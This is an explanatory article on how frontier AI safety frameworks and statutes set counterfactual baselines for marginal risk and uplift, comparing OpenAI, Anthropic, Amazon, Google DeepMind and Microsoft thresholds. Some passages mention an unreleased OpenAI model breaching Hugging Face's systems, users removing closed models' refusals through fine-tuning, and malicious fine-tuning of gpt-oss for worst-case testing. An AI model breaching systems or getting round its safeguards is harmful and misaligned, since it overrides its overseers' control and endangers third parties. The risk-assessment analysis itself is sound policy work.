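# Counterfactual baselines in frontier AI safety frameworks and statutes

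## What a baseline does in an AI risk claim

In AI risk assessment, a counterfactual baseline is the situation that would exist without a given model. Developers of the most capable models compare a new model against this baseline to estimate how much danger it adds, so the estimate depends on the baseline as much as on the model. For example, a chatbot that can explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium adds a great deal for a person who otherwise has no textbook or internet connection, but next to nothing for someone who already uses an equally able chatbot from another company. AI companies include such comparisons in their published safety policies, which the European Union and California now regulate.

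### Safety frameworks and why companies publish them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published the first ones in late 2023. Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. In the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing or stealing a model, or stop the model from acting harmfully, including refusals of dangerous requests, limits on access, and security around the files that hold the model's parameters. The Frontier Model Forum,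 an industry association of large developers, calls the link between thresholds and safeguards an "if-then" structure in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025): if a model crosses the threshold, then the safeguards must be in place before work continues.

Publishing a safety framework became an expectation in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, which announced the commitments, each company agreed to publish a framework and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below its own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams,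 Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts thirteen because it includes Shanghai AI Lab.

Legal duties followed voluntary commitments. The EU's AI Act regulates providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories adopt a Safety and Security Framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on a website devoted to the Act, the legal duties apply from 2 August 2025 and the European Commission can enforce them from a year later. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

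A phrase like "significantly help" means little until someone states the baseline, which is how much help a person would have had anyway.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift

Absolute risk is the total risk, with nothing subtracted. Marginal risk is what remains after the subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline

Uplift, a narrower idea, is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the baseline resources. Researchers state it as a difference or a ratio.

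In an invented example, 2 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task using a search engine and textbooks, and 6 of 100 similar novices complete it when they also have the model. The difference is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 3. A developer could correctly report that the model adds 4 points and that 94 in 100 novices still fail with it, while a critic could correctly report from the same data that the model triples the success rate. The ratio is also more sensitive to small changes when few people succeed without the model. If 1 person in the comparison group had succeeded instead of 2, the ratio would have risen from 3 to 6, while the difference would have risen only from 4 points to 5.

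For policy purposes, Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer thresholds that count extra deaths or damage rather than give a percentage increase. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, since heart attacks kill so many more people to begin with. They describe their approach as stating the increase "in absolute terms", which is easy to confuse with absolute risk, but the increase is still measured from a baseline.

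### How marginal risk entered AI policy

The practice of subtracting a baseline from AI risk entered policy through a debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Critics warned that these models would help people make bioweapons, malware and fake sexual images, and that developers could not recall a model once copies were circulating. Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and co-authors responded with a policy brief asking practitioners to weigh such risks relative to those of closed models or pre-existing technologies. The brief appears in the readings of *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness in AI.

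*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) turned the idea into a six-step procedure. An analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, presents evidence of the added risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The team then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. In the team's view, the incomplete studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not make them wrong.

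The team reached opposite conclusions in two cases. It judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use the new models too. It judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but a downloaded image model, once someone has adapted it to a particular victim, lets people with no skill make them, and some of these models run on a phone. Subtracting the baseline therefore does not always favour release, though early advocates of the method tended to be friendly to open models.

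The US government adopted the concept of marginal risk a few months later. Executive Order 14110 had called for a report on models with widely available weights, and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published it in July 2024. Under NTIA's definition, a risk is marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, is greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines or smaller models, and comes from future releases, beyond the risk from open-weight models already in circulation, since nobody can withdraw those. The third condition includes existing AI models in the baseline, which became contentious when developers did the same in their own frameworks.

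Commenters as different as Meta, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had urged NTIA to use marginal risk, and the agency's fact sheet on the report announced monitoring of open models but no mandatory restrictions. NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, a caveat that later users of the concept have not always repeated. It also conceded that most research is on models already released, so evidence that would justify a restriction might come too late for the restriction to work.

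NTIA's reason for measuring risk against a baseline was fairness between technologies. A regulator who looks only at the total risk from open models may restrict them more tightly than closed systems that pose much the same danger. Kapoor and colleagues had a related concern about which risks to attribute to a model. If a language model gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens that is also on the public internet, the transcript is weak evidence that the model adds risk.

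The main reason in safety frameworks is practical. Williams and colleagues observe that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context, and have left little evidence for estimating their probability. Aviation regulators can set a tolerable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have records of past flights and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that AI developers have no such history. Most developers therefore set thresholds on capability, which they can test, rather than on the probability of disaster.

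The expected harm from attacks in a decade is N × p × H, where N is the number of groups that attempt one, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a success. For biological weapons, nobody knows N or H with any precision. Suppose that a model raises p from 2% to 6% and changes nothing else. The risk triples whatever the values of N and H, because they cancel in the ratio. The absolute increase still depends on both. With ten attempts in a decade, the model adds an expected 0.4 successful attacks, and with one attempt it adds 0.04. An experiment with volunteers can therefore yield a ratio without any estimate of how often terrorists try, but a threshold in extra deaths, which Koessler and colleagues recommend, requires that estimate. The ratio is also wrong if the model leads more people to attempt attacks, because N then changes as well.

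Some researchers do try to estimate every factor. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the scenario without language models, estimates each of its parameters from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then works out what the models add. This method is hard to apply to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, because there is no earlier version of that event to supply a baseline. If the baseline is set to zero, subtracting it leaves the whole risk, so marginal and absolute risk are the same, and the ratio is undefined because it requires division by zero.

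### The five parts of a baseline

The phrase "existing tools" does not specify a baseline fully enough to run a comparison. A developer also has to decide which resources people may use, the cutoff date for those resources, who uses them, what outcome to measure, and whether any comparison model has its safeguards on.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 shows most of these in one clause. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" in creating known threats. The clause specifies the resources (unlimited access to tools), the date (2021), the person (a novice, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background) and the outcome (the creation of a known biological or chemical threat). The question about safeguards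 hardly arises, because few people in 2021 had a chatbot to consult.

Other developers were less specific about resources. Amazon's 2025 framework compares a model with "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues note that this might include other AI models, but the wording leaves that unclear. Microsoft's comparison explicitly includes "currently available open-weights models", so its baseline improves every time someone releases a better open-weight model. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards.

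A finding can reverse depending on who is assumed to be using the model. Sophisticated attackers already use programs that feed software malformed input until it breaks. A model that finds flaws at the same rate as those programs helps these attackers little, but a beginner may gain a lot from it. Microsoft's framework accordingly has separate levels for experts with doctorates, people with a general scientific education and people with no relevant skills.

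Outcomes in AI risk claims range from correct written answers to deaths. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", which a biology quiz does not measure directly. As Kapoor and colleagues remark, access to information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. A model could greatly improve written plans while barely improving laboratory results, and a developer who measured only the plans would overstate the danger. A developer could also understate the danger if the test left out a stage at which the model would have helped.

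A baseline depends on how well the comparison model's safeguards are assumed to work, which readers easily overlook. For example, a developer may be about to release an open-weight model when a closed chatbot of equal ability is already on the market. If the analyst assumes that the chatbot reliably refuses dangerous requests, it adds almost nothing to the baseline, and the new release appears to add a great deal. If a determined user is assumed to be able to get around the refusals, the baseline rises to the chatbot's full ability, and the release appears to add almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to examine this assumption rather than presume that closed models are safe. Users who pay to fine-tune a closed model through the developer's API have sometimes removed its protections in the process.

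### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Two of the five parts, the resources and the date, together determine whether earlier AI models belong in the comparison. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues asked whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own systems or only those of its competitors. The terms that have since caught on come from Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. After reviewing developers' policies, Alaga and Chen concluded that companies don't consistently specify which baseline they use, and recommended that they do.

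A baseline labeled "pre-AI" may still include strong AI models. Alaga and Chen give 2023-level technology as an example, but OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 both came out in 2023. A baseline set at the start of that year is nearly free of AI, while one set at the end includes both models. OpenAI avoids the problem by using 2021.

Williams and colleagues sort baselines more finely, into four types:

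| Baseline | What the new model has to beat | Pre-AI or post-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | People's results on specific tasks | Depends on the tools those people may use |
| A past date | The tools or models of a stated year | Pre-AI if the year is early enough |
| The developer's previous model | An earlier version from the same company | Post-AI |
| A competitor's model | A rival system already on the market | Post-AI |

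The human baseline differs from the other three because it compares the model with a person rather than with a world without the model. A model that performs worse than an expert virologist may still greatly help a novice who has no access to one. The competitor baseline is the most disputed of the four because a company that uses it may conclude that a rival's weak safeguards justify weakening its own.

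Inconsistent terminology makes the frameworks harder to compare. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts "static historical standards" with "marginal risk assessments", so it uses "marginal" only for comparisons with what is possible today. Alaga and Chen, and Williams and colleagues, also use it for comparisons with 2021 or 2023. A statement that a company "considers marginal risk" may therefore refer to a fixed baseline or a moving one.

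The inconsistency persists even though earlier papers identified it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published in April, found that developers were still using different baselines and warned that absolute risk could therefore rise across the industry undetected. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported the more basic gap that most current evaluations of open-weight models make no systematic comparison with existing tools and proprietary models.

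## Comparison with the internet and older tools

Under a pre-AI baseline, the help a model gives counts in full even if a rival's model, or the developer's own previous one, already gives the same help. OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written thresholds that lean towards such a baseline, but they differ in how much of it they specify.

### OpenAI's baselines of 2021 and 2024

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most specific clause. A model reaches its High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful" help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

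Real novices run into paywalls and licence fees. A novice with unlimited access to every journal and specialist program of 2021 would do better than a typical one, so a developer who applied the clause literally would measure less uplift than the typical novice gets. The word "tools" increases measured uplift because it excludes people. A chatbot's main advantage over a library may be that it can correct a beginner's mistakes as they happen. A tutor or microbiologist could do that too, but the novice in the baseline cannot consult one.

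OpenAI does not quantify "meaningful". It describes the danger behind the threshold as a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks with known agents, which suggests that it means a large effect. Two assessors could still accept the same data and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The comparison with 2021 is also hard to find in the testing. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on each covered model, with preset scores it calls indicative thresholds. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to its release, and use a version of the model that almost never refuses. They grade what the model can do, with no comparison group of people using older tools. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can ask for deeper checks such as laboratory studies before making an overall judgement. The 2021 baseline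 is therefore used mainly when someone sets the thresholds or weighs the results, and a reader cannot tell from a score alone how a novice in 2021 would have done.

OpenAI also mentions 2021 in its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Its "net new" criterion, which resembles one of Meta's, requires that nobody could cause the harm at the same scale or cost with existing tools "but without access to frontier AI". The criterion gives 2021 only as an example of a cutoff. The explicit exclusion of frontier AI matters more there, whereas the biology threshold relies on the date alone.

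Defining the baseline by date leaves some doubtful cases. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, since 2020, and DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in July 2021. Both therefore seem to belong in the 2021 baseline, though neither would have taught a novice much about culturing a pathogen.

OpenAI gives no reason for choosing 2021 where the year appears in the framework, and its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not mention the year. Presumably OpenAI chose 2021 because it was the last full year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. An official reason would settle the doubtful cases. If the baseline is meant to exclude AI that can give advice, it should leave out GPT-3 but can include AlphaFold 2. If it is meant to record the state of technology in a given year, it should include both.

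For AI self-improvement, OpenAI uses a later baseline date. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". This baseline is fixed, but it includes modern AI because OpenAI's researchers already had GPT-4 and coding assistants in 2024.

One of the two alternative tests for the Critical level of self-improvement also uses a 2024 baseline. A model meets the test if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks for a generation in 2024. This baseline is easier to measure than the one for biology, since the company can look up its own past pace. Outsiders cannot check it without the company's records and may disagree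 about which models count as a generation.

The cybersecurity thresholds contain no date. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. "Existing" could refer to the bottlenecks of April 2025 or to those on the day of the assessment. Under the second reading, a new model would not count as removing a bottleneck that attackers could already overcome with another model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially this one. The High threshold has larger consequences in cybersecurity than elsewhere because it is the only one for which OpenAI's table requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving inside the company.

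### How the wording changed from 2023, and whether it has changed again

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four risk levels, none of which specified a baseline year. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it rated a model Low if the model's information was about as useful as "existing resources (e.g., textbooks, search engines)". The higher levels referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" without repeating the comparison, so readers had to assume that the improvement was over those same resources. By 2025, OpenAI had replaced the list of resources with a baseline date. It had also dropped the Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its decisions.

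OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework rated a model Medium in cybersecurity if it made attackers more productive by a set factor, for example by saving more than half their time on key tasks (">2x time saved"). This was an uplift threshold in the strict sense, expressed as a ratio, although the beta did not specify which tools the attackers would otherwise have used. The 2025 cybersecurity thresholds dropped the ratio and instead describe what a model can do or which bottlenecks it removes.

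OpenAI is likely to revise the framework again. In July 2026 one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the following month that a rewrite was under way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to suit more capable models, but it gave no new thresholds or baselines.

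OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had become the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it linked to the April 2025 framework. In that framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the text before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. A separate May 2026 document on how OpenAI meets its legal duties kept the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). The baselines of 2021 and 2024 therefore appear to be still in use.

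The Astra decision also shows that a baseline matters little when a threshold describes a task the model can perform. OpenAI judged that Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers can establish that by watching the model work, without a comparison group of unaided attackers.

### Amazon, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

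Amazon's 2025 framework specifies the resources in its baseline but not a date. A model crosses the weapons threshold if its instruction gives people without subject expertise "material uplift" over public research and existing tools, enough for them to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. The cybersecurity threshold makes the same comparison for a moderately skilled attacker who uses the model to find and exploit valuable new flaws. The AI research threshold has no such baseline because it concerns a model that could replace human researchers entirely.

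Anthropic began with a comparison much like Amazon's and later removed it from the threshold. In September 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy described the dangerous level as a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with non-AI baselines such as search engines or textbooks. By version 2.2, in force from May 2025, the lower weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, and the higher one covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Neither threshold included a date or a list of tools. The 2023 baseline that the Frontier Model Forum attributes to Anthropic was part of the company's assessment of a model, not of the threshold.

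Anthropic did use a dated baseline for AI research. Under version 2 of its policy, one threshold would be met if effective training compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Effective training compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35 times a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times. Like OpenAI's 2024 baseline, the 2018–2024 period included some AI assistance, but it let the company state the comparison as a number.

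Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, separated known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones. For known weapons, it kept the phrase "significantly help" and the reference to people with a basic technical background. For novel weapons, it referred to help for actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and to damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The pandemic is a baseline for the size of the harm, not for what such a team could do without the model.

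Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 26 May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that follows changes in companies' documents, the model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas adds that Anthropic considers this a clarification, not a substantive change. The comparison does seem different, however. An assessor previously had to work out how much better a team would do with the model, but now compares the model with a human expert and does not consider the tools the team already has. A model that greatly speeds up a competent team but cannot replace the world's best specialists might therefore meet the older threshold but not the newer one. The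 policy (Anthropic, 2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift in certain reference scenarios to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The level for cyberattacks uses the same phrase. "Additional" implies a comparison with a baseline, but Google DeepMind does not specify one. The February 2025 version had defined the cyber uplift as a tenfold or greater reduction in the cost or resources of a serious attack. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind dropped the number when it rewrote the threshold. Its level for the acceleration of AI research refers to "historical rates" of progress, which dates the baseline only vaguely.

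| Threshold | Date | Resources in the baseline | Person or activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High (2025) | 2021 | Unlimited access to that year's tools | Novices with basic relevant training |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High (2025) | 2024 | None | OpenAI's own researchers |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High (2025) | None | None | Cyber operations in general |
| OpenAI, weapons, Low (2023) | None | Textbooks, search engines | Not specified |
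| Amazon, weapons (2025) | None | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | People without subject expertise |
| Anthropic, misuse, version 1 (2023) | None | Search engines or textbooks, without AI | Not specified |
| Anthropic, weapons, lower threshold, version 2.2 (2025) | None | None | People with a basic technical background |
| Google DeepMind, weapons (2025) | None | None | Actors with low to medium resources |
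| Google DeepMind, acceleration of AI research (2025) | "Historical rates" | None | AI development |

### The case for a frozen baseline

The best argument for fixing the baseline at a past date is that it captures the total of many small increases. Suppose that 2 in 100 novices complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and that each of six successive models raises the number by 2, reaching 14 with the sixth. Suppose also that a developer treats an increase of 10 percentage points as serious. If it compares each model with the one before, it finds an increase of 2 points every time and never takes action. If it compares each model with the tools of 2021, it finds a 10-point increase at the fifth model.

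The arithmetic is simple. If p₀ is the success rate with the old tools and p₁ to pₙ are the rates with successive models, then

pₙ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)

The frozen baseline captures the total increase across all the models, while the moving baseline captures only the increase from the latest one. Ratios make the moving baseline look even more reassuring. In the example, the first model doubles the success rate, the second multiplies it by 1.5, and the sixth by less than 1.2, although each adds the same 2 percentage points. Compared with the 2021 baseline, the sixth model multiplies the rate by 7.

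In principle, somebody could recover the total by adding up the individual steps, but every developer would have to publish its result on the same task and with similar participants, including for models that came out between one company's releases. No such series exists, and a company that uses a frozen baseline does not need one.

With a frozen baseline, the result also does not depend on the order of release. If two companies release equally capable models a week apart, a comparison with whatever is already available assigns all of the added risk to the first company and almost none to the second, while a comparison with 2021 gives both the same figure. A frozen baseline also prevents a company from making its next model look safer by releasing the current one, which is possible if its own products count towards the baseline. Because the date is known in advance, a company can plan its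 safeguards years ahead without guessing what its competitors will have released.

A company cannot use a frozen baseline, however, to predict what will happen if it decides not to release a model. If anyone can already download a sixth model, building refusals into a seventh prevents little of the harm represented by the figure of 14 in 100. That figure measures how much AI as a whole has changed the situation since 2021, and part of the change was beyond the company's control. Defenders of the frozen baseline can reply that the total change is what society should care about, since victims are no better off if the risk arrived in six steps. I think they are right about what to monitor, but this does not settle how much of the total a single company should be held responsible for.

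### Reconstructing 2021

To run the comparison, a developer has to give some people the tools of 2021, which is difficult. Some web pages from that year have disappeared or changed. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and many of the pages they list contain AI-written text. A laboratory can block chatbots, restrict search results by date or supply an offline collection of books and papers, but these measures only approximate the tools of 2021. If newer material gets through, the baseline group does better than it would have in 2021 and the developer understates the uplift, whereas missing old pages lead the developer to overstate it.

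The participants have changed as well. A biology student in 2026 may have learned part of the subject from a chatbot and would bring that knowledge to the experiment. The same student may be worse at using a search engine than a student in 2021, from lack of practice. The first effect would raise the baseline and the second would lower it, and nobody can say in advance which is larger.

A less obvious problem concerns the group that has the model. OpenAI's clause fixes the tools of the baseline novice but does not specify what else the novice with the model may use. If that person has today's internet and laboratory kits, the comparison includes every improvement since 2021, whether or not AI had anything to do with it:

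measured difference = (model plus today's tools − today's tools without AI) + (today's tools without AI − tools of 2021)

The second bracket might include cheaper equipment or a clearer published protocol. To isolate the effect of AI, the developer would have to limit both groups to the tools available in 2021 and give only one group the model. Trials that compare a model with ordinary internet access don't have to recreate a past year, but they don't measure what OpenAI's clause describes.

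The clause needs a more precise baseline for some tasks than for others. Novices with the tools of 2021 may fail almost every time at a task as difficult as producing a pathogen. If 20 in 100 succeed with the model and between 0 and 2 would succeed without it, the difference is 18 to 20 percentage points, so a poor reconstruction of the baseline matters little. The ratio, however, could be anything from 10 upwards. For a single laboratory step that many novices can manage without the model, an error of a few points in the baseline could decide whether the help counts as meaningful.

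A rough reconstruction is therefore good enough for the hardest tasks, provided that the developer reports differences. OpenAI's clause may work this way in practice. If everyone agrees that novices in 2021 could almost never do a task, the date mainly serves to exclude modern AI from the baseline, and testers can focus on what the model makes possible.

### A threshold that many models have crossed

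If the baseline is frozen, any model at least as capable as one that has passed a threshold will pass it too. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its systems as High in biology as a precaution, starting with ChatGPT agent. Measured against the tools of 2021, any more capable successor will also be High, so checking whether a new model has crossed the threshold soon stops being informative.

A threshold with a fixed baseline can still be useful as a rule when many models cross it. A fire code still serves its purpose when every building on a street is tall enough to need a second staircase. If High means that a developer must have strong protections before release, then every High model should have them, including the twentieth. Under a moving baseline, the first company to cross would need protections, but the others could argue that they had added nothing.

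The threshold does lose its value as a warning, because one model might raise the novices' success rate by 10 points and another by 60, and both would be High. The next level on OpenAI's biology scale, Critical, requires a model that enables experts to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Risk could grow a great deal between those levels without any change of label. Comparison with the frozen baseline still distinguishes the two models, so the remedy is to publish the measured difference from 2021 alongside the level, and perhaps to add a level in between.

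When several rivals have crossed an old threshold, a company may see little point in costly protections that others do without. OpenAI has an adjustment clause for that situation, and its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI therefore uses the 2021 baseline to decide whether a model counts as High, but the current state of the market can influence how it responds.

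### What counts as an existing tool

Amazon's phrase "existing tools" may or may not include other AI models, as Williams and colleagues noticed, though the example of internet search favours the narrow reading that excludes them. A company could find that its model gives novices no material uplift if it counts an equally helpful rival model as an existing tool, but a great deal of uplift if it does not. Both findings would be consistent with the published text, and a reader could not tell which reading the company had used.

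Even a baseline that gives a novice only a search engine now includes some help from a language model, because Google began putting AI-generated summaries above its ordinary search results in the United States in May 2024. The examples in OpenAI's beta framework, textbooks and search engines, have the same weakness. When OpenAI wrote that list in December 2023, those tools offered little AI advice.

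Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm" and Anthropic's "significantly help" leave even more to the assessor's judgment because they include no examples. Under either phrase, a company could apply a strict pre-AI baseline or switch to comparing with current models without changing the wording.

A few words can close most of the gap, as OpenAI's "net new" criterion shows. A threshold that measured help against existing tools "without access to frontier AI" would exclude rival chatbots from the baseline whatever the date of the assessment. The developer would still have to decide whether an AI summary in a search engine counts as frontier AI, and how to treat older models that were frontier models when released. A description is more useful for the search summaries and a date for the older models, which is a reason to include both.

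## Comparison with AI models already available

A company cannot use a frozen baseline to work out what would happen if it held a model back, so supporters of a post-AI baseline compare the new model with the world on the day of the decision, including rival chatbots and models that anyone can download. They think that if a model is no more helpful than one already on the internet, strict refusals mostly hinder students and vaccine researchers.

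NTIA reasoned this way about open-weight models in 2024. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to their competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

### Judging a model and lowering its safeguards

A company can use rival models to decide how dangerous its own model is, or to decide how much protection a dangerous model needs. Microsoft's February 2025 framework uses them to judge danger. After testing a model and weighing outside factors, Microsoft decides whether the model has a dangerous capability and at what level, taking into account its uplift over available tools and information, including open-weight models. OpenAI measures danger in biology against the tools available in 2021, but an adjustment clause lets it lower its safeguards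 afterwards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

Suppose that 2 of 100 novices complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 20 complete it with the best open-weight model, and 22 complete it with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points to the 2021 figure and 2 points to the open-weight figure. Under Microsoft's method, the 2-point increase could leave the model below a dangerous level, and the framework would then require no special safeguards. Under OpenAI's method, the model would probably be rated High, and the company has promised to announce any exception that weakens its safeguards. Outsiders are much more likely to notice an announced exception than to notice that a company gave a model a lower rating because a competitor's model was already on the internet.

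Microsoft's choice of open-weight models makes the comparison easier to check. Anyone can download such a model, test it and remove its refusals, so an analyst can use its full ability as the baseline without guessing how well its safeguards work.

### What OpenAI found when it compared gpt-oss with its rivals

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it used both a fixed threshold and a moving comparison. Its Preparedness Framework calls for testing with the same access that attackers will have. For a downloadable model, that includes fine-tuning, or further training on chosen material. Before the release, a team at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025).

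The team compared the fine-tuned versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold. Compared with the other open-weight models, gpt-oss might raise biological capability slightly, but it did not substantially advance what people could already do with models they could download. On most of the biology tests, the other open-weight models scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any malicious training, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. OpenAI said the findings contributed to its decision to release the models.

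The study is a weak precedent for releasing a model on the grounds that its marginal risk is low, though it is sometimes used that way. The worst-case versions of gpt-oss were below the High threshold, so OpenAI's framework would have allowed the release even if no other open-weight model had existed. The gpt-oss results do not show what OpenAI would do in the harder case of a model that crossed the threshold but added little to what rivals offered.

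The rival models in the study had all come out earlier in 2025. If OpenAI had made the same comparison at the end of 2024, none of them would have been available, and gpt-oss would have looked like a much larger step.

### How fast the baseline moves

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. On that estimate, if only a closed model had an ability in January, a downloadable model would have it by around May. The closed model's absolute risk would be the same by then, but its marginal risk relative to open models would have fallen to almost nothing.

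Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a longer lag, but for Chinese models rather than open-weight ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he puts leading American companies a few months apart and Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the two estimates overlap, but some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American. The lag that matters for a threshold is the one in biology or hacking, which may differ from the lag in general ability.

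When open-weight models lag by four months, the date of a risk assessment can determine its result. Anthropic now publishes company-wide risk reports every three to six months. A model that is far ahead of every open-weight model in one report could be level with several of them by the next, and a reader who saw only the marginal risk figure might think that Anthropic had made the model safer.

The short lag also weakens the case for expensive safeguards on closed models, since they may delay an attacker by only a few months. The value of a delay depends on the threat. In four months, software companies can find and fix many of the flaws that a new model can exploit, if they get access to it first. That is little time to develop and distribute a vaccine, so the same delay protects less against a biological attack.

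### The adjustment clauses

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with government authorities. Williams and colleagues trace how this exception later widened.

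In October 2024 Anthropic extended the exception to an ordinary competitive situation, and kept that wording in its May 2025 version. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

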